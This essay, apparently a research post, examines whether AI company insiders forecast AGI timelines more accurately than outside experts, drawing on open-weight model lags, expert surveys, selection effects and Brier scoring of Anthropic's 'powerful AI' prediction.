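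Employees with access to an unreleased model don't necessarily know what it will do in the world. ChatGPT's reception in 2022 seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which was much better than most people, including staff at American companies, had expected. Inside knowledge may even make such surprises more likely. A reader of Buck's essay suggested that employees who believe only their company knows how to achieve some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms have dismissed startups.

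### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders learn most about training methods from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose developers often publish a paper describing the training. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has compared these recipes. In one, GLM-5's developers trained it on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on multi-step tasks and finally on general behavior. Frontier companies may train their models differently, but the published recipes show what is enough to get close to those models.

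Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power went into a model. A standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developers reported training the underlying model on about 14.8 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists 4.0 × 10²⁴ for a later version of R1 and labels that figure "Confident". Its estimate for GPT-5, a closed model, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it labels "Speculative". It gives no figure for many newer closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

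When a model is secret, outsiders can still use a company's chips and data centers to estimate an upper limit on the computation used to train it. A company that runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 90 days can train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can narrow down the number of chips from satellite images, power contracts and chip sales, but they can learn much less from these sources about what the chips are doing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and outsiders rarely hear about the results.

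Public benchmarks alone revealed the speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found in several measures. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. An employee who knows how much computing power goes to reinforcement learning could judge the argument for a slowdown far better than an outsider.

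Papers and job changes can reveal a company's direction. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites hints that OpenAI was working on reasoning, including a paper on rewarding each step of a model's working and the hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. These clues are easier to interpret in hindsight, because many papers and hires lead to nothing.

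Once a company releases something new, others can often reconstruct it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because other teams can then work on it without worrying that the idea is a dead end.

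### Do open-weight models show that there are few secrets?

If frontier companies had many valuable secret techniques, developers without them should be far behind. Several groups have measured this lag, which is a rough test of how many such techniques the companies have.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports a comparison of time horizons by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes the engineer Sebastian Raschka's running comparison on a fixed index. Britain's AI Security Institute gives results for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier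 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a separate hacking index and lists older findings.

| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, time horizons, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
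| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are short for developers with so little computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This shortage must cause part of the lag, so secret techniques can account for less of it. Buck relies on this argument when he says that companies don't have much "secret sauce".

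The gap is probably larger in real work than on the benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they selected.

Distillation weakens the test further. Training a model on a stronger model's answers passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how its developers produced them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If open-weight developers keep up mainly through distillation, frontier companies could have many valuable secrets even though their rivals are only a few months behind.

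There is no agreement on how much distillation helps. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model on R1's answers, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3% for R1. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%.

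Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the importance of distillation is exaggerated and declining. Distillation gives a model a useful start in a new subject, but developers then need a long program of reinforcement learning, which contributes a growing share of the final ability. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

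Know-how can spread without anyone copying answers, since a private method may be for sale a year later. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and trailing companies buy them later at a steep discount.

One reader of Buck Shlegeris's essay believed that companies had kept many trade secrets, but couldn't reconcile this with open models' short lag behind the frontier. The reader offered three explanations: distillation helps open models more than Shlegeris allows, open models are worse than they look, or the secrets don't matter much. The published measurements aren't enough to distinguish between them.

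They also start counting too late. Each one compares public release dates, so it measures how quickly rivals catch up with something they can already see. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's measure, but about fourteen months had passed since the first rumors of the work behind o1. The open-weight lag is decent evidence that secrecy about released models doesn't delay well-funded rivals by much more than half a year, but it is almost no evidence about unreleased methods, which are the ones a company's current employees know about.

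### What a 2.5-month lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every d months, someone 2.5 months ahead sees horizons 2^(2.5/d) times as long. This treats Shlegeris's estimate as a lead in ability, which is only roughly correct.

The table uses three doubling times: METR's original estimate of seven months, the pace since 2023 of about 131 days from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. It assumes the best public horizon is 27 hours. Ten more doublings would bring that to about 28,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

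| Doubling time | Lead as a factor | Horizon an insider would see | Outsider's forecast for ten doublings | Insider's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 35 hours | 70 months | 67.5 months |
| 4.3 months | 1.5 | 40 hours | 43 months | 40.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.6 | 44 hours | 36 months | 33.5 months |

A factor of 1.3 to 1.6 is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, spanned a factor of 13. An employee may notice that the new model is better at their own work, but would struggle to prove it with a single test of this kind.

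Employees' lead over the public is still very useful for predicting the next three months. Most models a company will release in that time already exist, and its employees may have been using them for weeks. They have to guess release dates and what rivals will do, but they hardly need to forecast what their own company's next model can do.

In the table, inside knowledge moves each forecast by 2.5 months, while the choice of doubling time moves it by 34 months. Inside knowledge helps far less with a date ten years away, because 2.5 months is about 2% of the wait. People with long timelines also tend to doubt that success on benchmarks will carry over to messy jobs, or that companies can keep finding the money, chips and electricity to continue the trend, and using next quarter's model doesn't settle either question.

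Private information about the pace of progress, such as the Chinchilla laws or the disappointing results from reinforcement learning, could shift a forecast of a distant date by years. Buck thinks labs have fewer such secrets than they used to, although he might not have heard of them.

If progress accelerates, the same lead becomes more valuable. If horizons doubled every month, a 2.5-month lead would amount to a factor of almost 6 in horizon length. Buck warns that outside researchers two months behind might then find much of their work irrelevant, and that the public might give its views only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

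The lead could also grow, even if companies kept releasing models promptly. Buck expects them to sell more finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, in which customers can't see exactly what the underlying model is doing. Less gossip might reach outsiders too. Reporting requirements such as California's could offset some of this, but he expects outsiders to find it harder to learn what the leading company is doing just when they most need to know.

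## Do insiders expect advanced AI sooner than other experts?

Insiders expect advanced AI sooner than other experts, but the size of the gap depends on which insiders are compared. The heads of frontier companies, and Anthropic's staff as a group, expect it within a few years, while many academics and economists expect it to take decades. But AI company employees on mixed expert panels give forecasts close to everyone else's. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked large samples of both frontier company staff and outside experts the same question about AGI at the same time, so every comparison has to allow for differences in wording, date or sample.

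### Polls from 2012 to 2024

Even before there were frontier companies in today's sense, people who set out to build general AI expected it sooner than their colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. The median answer was 2050 among 29 of the most-cited authors in AI. It was 2040 among 72 people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, who mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of general AI. No company then had anything like today's internal models, so the ten-year gap probably reflects who chose to attend the conferences.

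Press reports in 2020 described an internal OpenAI poll in which about half of the staff expected AGI within 15 years, or by about 2035. Without the exact question or the number of people who answered, the poll is only a rough indication of what insiders thought.

The best-known forecast from AI researchers in general was then 2061. It came from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its surveys ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reported that the median had moved to 2047 among 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023.

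AI Impacts received answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but published the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. The median answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% of the people invited had replied. AI Impacts thinks frontier company researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names.

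The standard survey of AI researchers therefore mostly covers outsiders, and its answers are two years old. The median forecast moved five years closer in the 14 months before December 2024. If it has kept moving closer, comparing the survey with what insiders say today overstates the gap between the two groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys, planned to run for three years, of experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

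The panel's 57 industry members did not stand out as having much shorter timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute found that differences among the four professions were statistically small. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes about technology, reviewed the panel's early results and found a larger contrast between the median expert and the leaders of frontier companies, who expect much faster progress.

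A group of 57 is too small to reveal a modest difference. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the industry members and the computer scientists would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. LEAP forecasts are probabilities and dates, so this is only a rough guide. LEAP also groups people by profession, not by access to unreleased models. An engineer at a company that builds products on other companies' models works in the industry but may know no more about the next frontier model than a professor does.

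In a survey from November and December 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). By the spring, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

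In the same survey, panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The definition required AI on the market that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

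The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. The second number is easy to mistake for an ordinary median, but it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Putting the chance back in takes one multiplication:

P(AGI by year y) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year y, if it comes before 2100)

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Implied overall chance |
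|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

Combining group medians in this way is approximate. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 20%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 18%, 40% and 10%, with a median of 18%. Multiplying medians gives the right answer if the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

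### AI company employees and the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited AI company employees as a separate group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they drew random samples of research and engineering staff from frontier model developers, companies with top scores on public leaderboards, and well-funded AI startups. The final sample had 27 of these employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

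The median employee expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030, and the medians of the other groups were the same or within 0.1 percentage points. All five groups also expected substantial advances in AI by then.

For most other results, Karger and colleagues grouped the company employees with the policy researchers as "AI experts". Panelists chose among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the combined chance of the moderate and rapid scenarios.

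| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth in the late 2040s | The same, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI experts and economists differed by only one percentage point on how likely substantial progress was, far less than the AI experts differed among themselves. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a chance below about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The two professions disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, with AI experts forecasting higher growth. The AI experts' figures combine employees with policy researchers, so they don't show which group accounted for the higher forecasts.

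The sample also probably left out senior researchers who were busy training frontier models. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. They reweighted the economists' answers to correct for who had replied, but the AI company group was too small for that. They caution that that group's results describe only the people who took part.

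### Anthropic's staff

A much larger sample of insiders produced very different results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with the American public. Anthropic polled 1,334 staff, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected 28%.

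The median Anthropic employee also expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new model by the end of 2030, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site that cites Business Insider.

This survey compares Anthropic's staff with the general public, so it can't directly show how far the staff differ from other experts. For a closer comparison, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Americans who work in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. The gap between Anthropic's staff and those users is 35 points, compared with 47 points between the staff and all US workers.

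*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) compared insiders with academics more directly. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities. Both groups expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at AI development, but the academics were more skeptical that this would lead to explosive growth. Interviews with 25 people can identify differences between the groups but can't establish how many researchers hold each view.

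### What company leaders expect

The shortest timelines come from the people who run or founded the companies, each of whom has a different threshold in mind.

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines it partly by intelligence: it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. He wrote in January 2026 that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. At Davos that month he projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).
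- Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, predicted in May 2026 that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028 (AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*).
- Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in "It's Soon". Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a test for it: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.
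- Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's report "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" of November 2026. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks a typical person can.

Hassabis and Legg come from the same company, but Hassabis uses a much more demanding standard. A system could match a typical office worker and still be far from able to discover general relativity, so their dates may be consistent.

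Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the founders and the LEAP experts. Legg's threshold is lower than the panel's, but his 65% chance before 2028 is still very far from the panel's 20% chance by 2039. Hassabis's threshold is in some ways higher than the panel's, yet he expects AI to reach it decades earlier than the median expert does.

Some outsiders have equally short timelines. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Mother Jones cautions that many premises behind such forecasts are hotly contested, and even the AI safety community mostly expects the extreme dangers to be years away.

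Another small survey of researchers produced early dates. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 AI paper authors in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

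| Who | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI on the market beats top professionals at non-physical work | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
| 103 published AI researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | 47% say now or within two years |
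| 1,334 Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI is smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Possibly in one to two years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI does the mental tasks a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |

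### How much private information could explain

If insiders expect AGI sooner because of what they have seen, outsiders have a good reason to move their forecasts closer to insiders'. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic's data pose a problem for this explanation. About a quarter of both staff and the public thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If access to better models were the main cause of this gap, staff should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did.

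That argument has some force but isn't decisive. Two groups can reach the same average for different reasons, and someone who has never tried to get a publishable study out of an AI model may overrate the model. Staff may also have private evidence about the pace of progress, and so could agree with the public about current AI but still expect much more by 2027.

The forecasts of company leaders and the median LEAP expert are roughly 30 years apart. The 2.5 months of foresight in Buck Shlegeris's estimate could not explain a gap that large on its own.

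None of the surveys can isolate this effect. Neither LEAP nor Karger and colleagues break down forecasts by whether respondents had access to internal models. Anthropic's staff do have such access, but they differ from the public in many other ways, including their training, their work and how much AI they can afford to use.

### Definitions and the wording of questions

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by more than the whole gap between insiders and outsiders. AI researchers' dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and for full automation of labor were once 69 years apart, and they were still 56 years apart in AI Impacts' latest survey, where the median date for automating every occupation was 2098. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the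 answers are so far apart, though it thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions contribute.

Estimates depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays fixed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some researchers name the year by which the chance will reach a given level, while others give the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

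Analyzing the surveys adds more uncertainty. Each researcher gives only a few points on a probability curve, so the analyst must guess the rest and then combine the curves of hundreds of people who disagree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps depend on judgment.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute initially presented a LEAP result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by that year and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". This differs from the probability of rapid progress, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote differs from their chance of winning. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in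 *Introducing LEAP*.

Growth forecasts can depend heavily on the method used to obtain them. Karger and colleagues showed people the historical figures and asked them directly for a growth rate. The public's median forecast was 2.4% for the years up to 2030. Anthropic's researchers instead calculated a growth rate from people's answers to other questions. ITHome reports that their median results for 2030 were 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff.

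The public's figure is more than twice as high by the indirect method, so part of the 17.1% probably comes from the method too. But Anthropic's staff are still about 12 points above the public by that method, while the AI company employees surveyed by Karger and colleagues matched the public. Either Anthropic's staff are unusual even among people who work in AI, or people who expect AI to do most work by 2030 don't factor that into a growth forecast when asked for one directly.

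### Who chooses to work at these companies

People who believe that AGI is close have a strong reason to join a company that is trying to build it. This could give the staff short timelines even if the job taught them nothing. Suppose 20% of qualified engineers expect AGI within five years, and that these engineers are four times as likely as the rest to join a frontier company. Their share of its staff would be:

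(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

Half of the company would then expect AGI within five years, compared with a fifth of the profession, even before anyone had seen an internal model. These numbers are invented, but Müller and Bostrom's poll suggests the effect is real. People who chose to attend a conference on general AI expected it ten years sooner than the most-cited authors did.

Selection would continue after hiring, because employees who stop believing in the company's goal are more likely to leave. Those who stay spend their days among colleagues who believe in it. A survey could separate selection from private information by asking new recruits for their timelines before they start and again a year later. If their forecasts shortened more than those of similar people who had taken jobs elsewhere, something about working at the company would be responsible, though it might be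 the influence of colleagues rather than knowledge of internal models. None of these surveys followed people as they changed jobs.

### How quickly AI spreads

Economists and AI company leaders often disagree about what happens after an AI capability exists. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in their survey. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from the economic results people expected within each AI scenario, rather than from the odds they gave each scenario.

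An economist might expect growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress and 2.5% otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would add less than 0.4 percentage points to that economist's overall forecast. Economists and AI experts differ by 1.8 points in their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario.

Economists expected modest effects partly because electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. They added that power plants and data centers are slow to build and that an aging population will hold growth back. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own scenarios, even extraordinary AI has little economic effect if nobody uses it.

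Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out the fullest version of this view in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. A hospital that could replace half of its paperwork with AI still has to rewrite its procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

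Slow adoption can explain why an economist and a chief executive disagree about growth or jobs in 2030. It explains much less of the disagreement over when AGI will exist, because LEAP's definition requires AI to be on the market at a tolerable price but not to be widely used. Doubts about benchmarks may matter more to that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of two outside forecasters, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think good benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AI that can do everything people do, so two people who predict the same scores for next year's models can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

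## How accurate have insiders and outsiders been so far?

Outsiders have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would gain narrow abilities that anyone can check, such as winning gold at the mathematics olympiad. Insiders' record is harder to judge, because they rarely give probabilities and their boldest prediction isn't due until 2027. Two of their best-known forecasts have come due. One was wrong on its plainest reading, and the other was right by the company's own measurements.

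### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, a judge needs an event that people can check, a date by which it should happen and a probability. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened by the date and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

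In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups did very badly, though the specialists did slightly better. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), the squared error was about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists.

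The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The second term is luck, which the forecaster can't change. A single result is weak evidence, because events with a true chance of 10% still happen about one time in ten. Judges therefore average the score over many questions.

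Company statements often leave out the probability. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That is compatible with almost any probability, and the score depends on which one a reader fills in:

| Probability the reader assumes | Score if powerful AI arrives by then | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |
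| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Anthropic could cite the statement as a success if powerful AI came in 2027, and could fairly say it had not been wrong if powerful AI came in 2035.

### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

Anthropic also made the prediction in stronger words on the web page announcing its submission, where it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei had written only that such AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In the submission itself, Anthropic also said without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

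Besides the Nobel-level intelligence in Amodei's definition, Anthropic expected powerful AI to be able to use every digital interface an office worker uses, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. Anthropic gave no test for any of this.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in November 2025, turned the prediction into one that could fail. Greenblatt inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI should be able to:

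- do virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as human researchers would
- do virtually all the scientific research that any one company's staff can do remotely, in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to automate them all at once.

He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". The first ability should be the easiest to judge, at least for company staff. Anthropic didn't give a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

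Greenblatt's own estimate was 6%. Anthropic will score 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, while he will score 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. His forecast has the better expected score if the true chance was below 28%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

He worked out which milestones AI should reach along the way, so that he could test the prediction before 2027. He took the order of events from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which comparable AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the world had reached only the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months of events to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage could take only about 60% as long as in the scenario. On this schedule, AI would usually complete two-week engineering tasks by June 2026, complete many-month tasks by September,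 and fully automate research engineering by December.

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower. He argued mainly that Anthropic's date required a sharp break from existing trends. On METR's trend, the 50% time horizon would reach 16 hours and the 80% horizon 3 hours at the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons on a company's real engineering tasks were about half as long as on METR's tests, so he expected AI to typically complete tasks that take nearly a day by December.

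He considered several reasons the trend might not hold. AI could speed up its own development well before it automated engineering, but he estimated that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Time horizons could start to grow faster than exponentially, but that shift would have to happen almost entirely within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that big happen about once a decade.

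He had more sympathy for another objection. In 18 months, AI had gone from barely able to do multi-step software work to decent at it, so perhaps another 18 months would be enough to automate it, even if extrapolating METR's data suggested otherwise. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. Even if that happened, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not, since AI that can do everything else might come one to four years after fully automated engineering.

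### How the two forecasts stand now

Anthropic's prediction is not yet due. The evidence so far is awkward for both sides.

| | Schedule needed for Anthropic's date | Greenblatt's expectation for December 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Far above trend | About 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| A company's own engineering or research tasks | Many months by September, all engineering by December | Nearly a day | At OpenAI in October, 35% success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
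| Huge software projects that are easy to check | October or November 2026 | Later | Months of useful work in Greenblatt's own trials by March 2026 |

Greenblatt's benchmark forecast was too slow by about seven months, but he also underestimated the gap between benchmarks and company work. Halving METR's November figure of 27 hours gives 13.5 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded only about half the time on tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR time tasks differently. His two errors partly canceled, and his expectations for day-to-day engineering at the end of 2026 look much closer to OpenAI's data than the schedule for Anthropic's date does.

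His largest error concerned tasks that software can check easily. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported Greenblatt's trials with publicly available models. On two very large software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, but now estimated they were about twenty times as long. He attributed this to AI's ability to write a set of tests and keep working until its program passes them, so that individual mistakes don't matter much.

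The same setup did far worse on an AI research problem, making a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It struggled to find good ideas and to choose among them. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but he still thought AI's judgment was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

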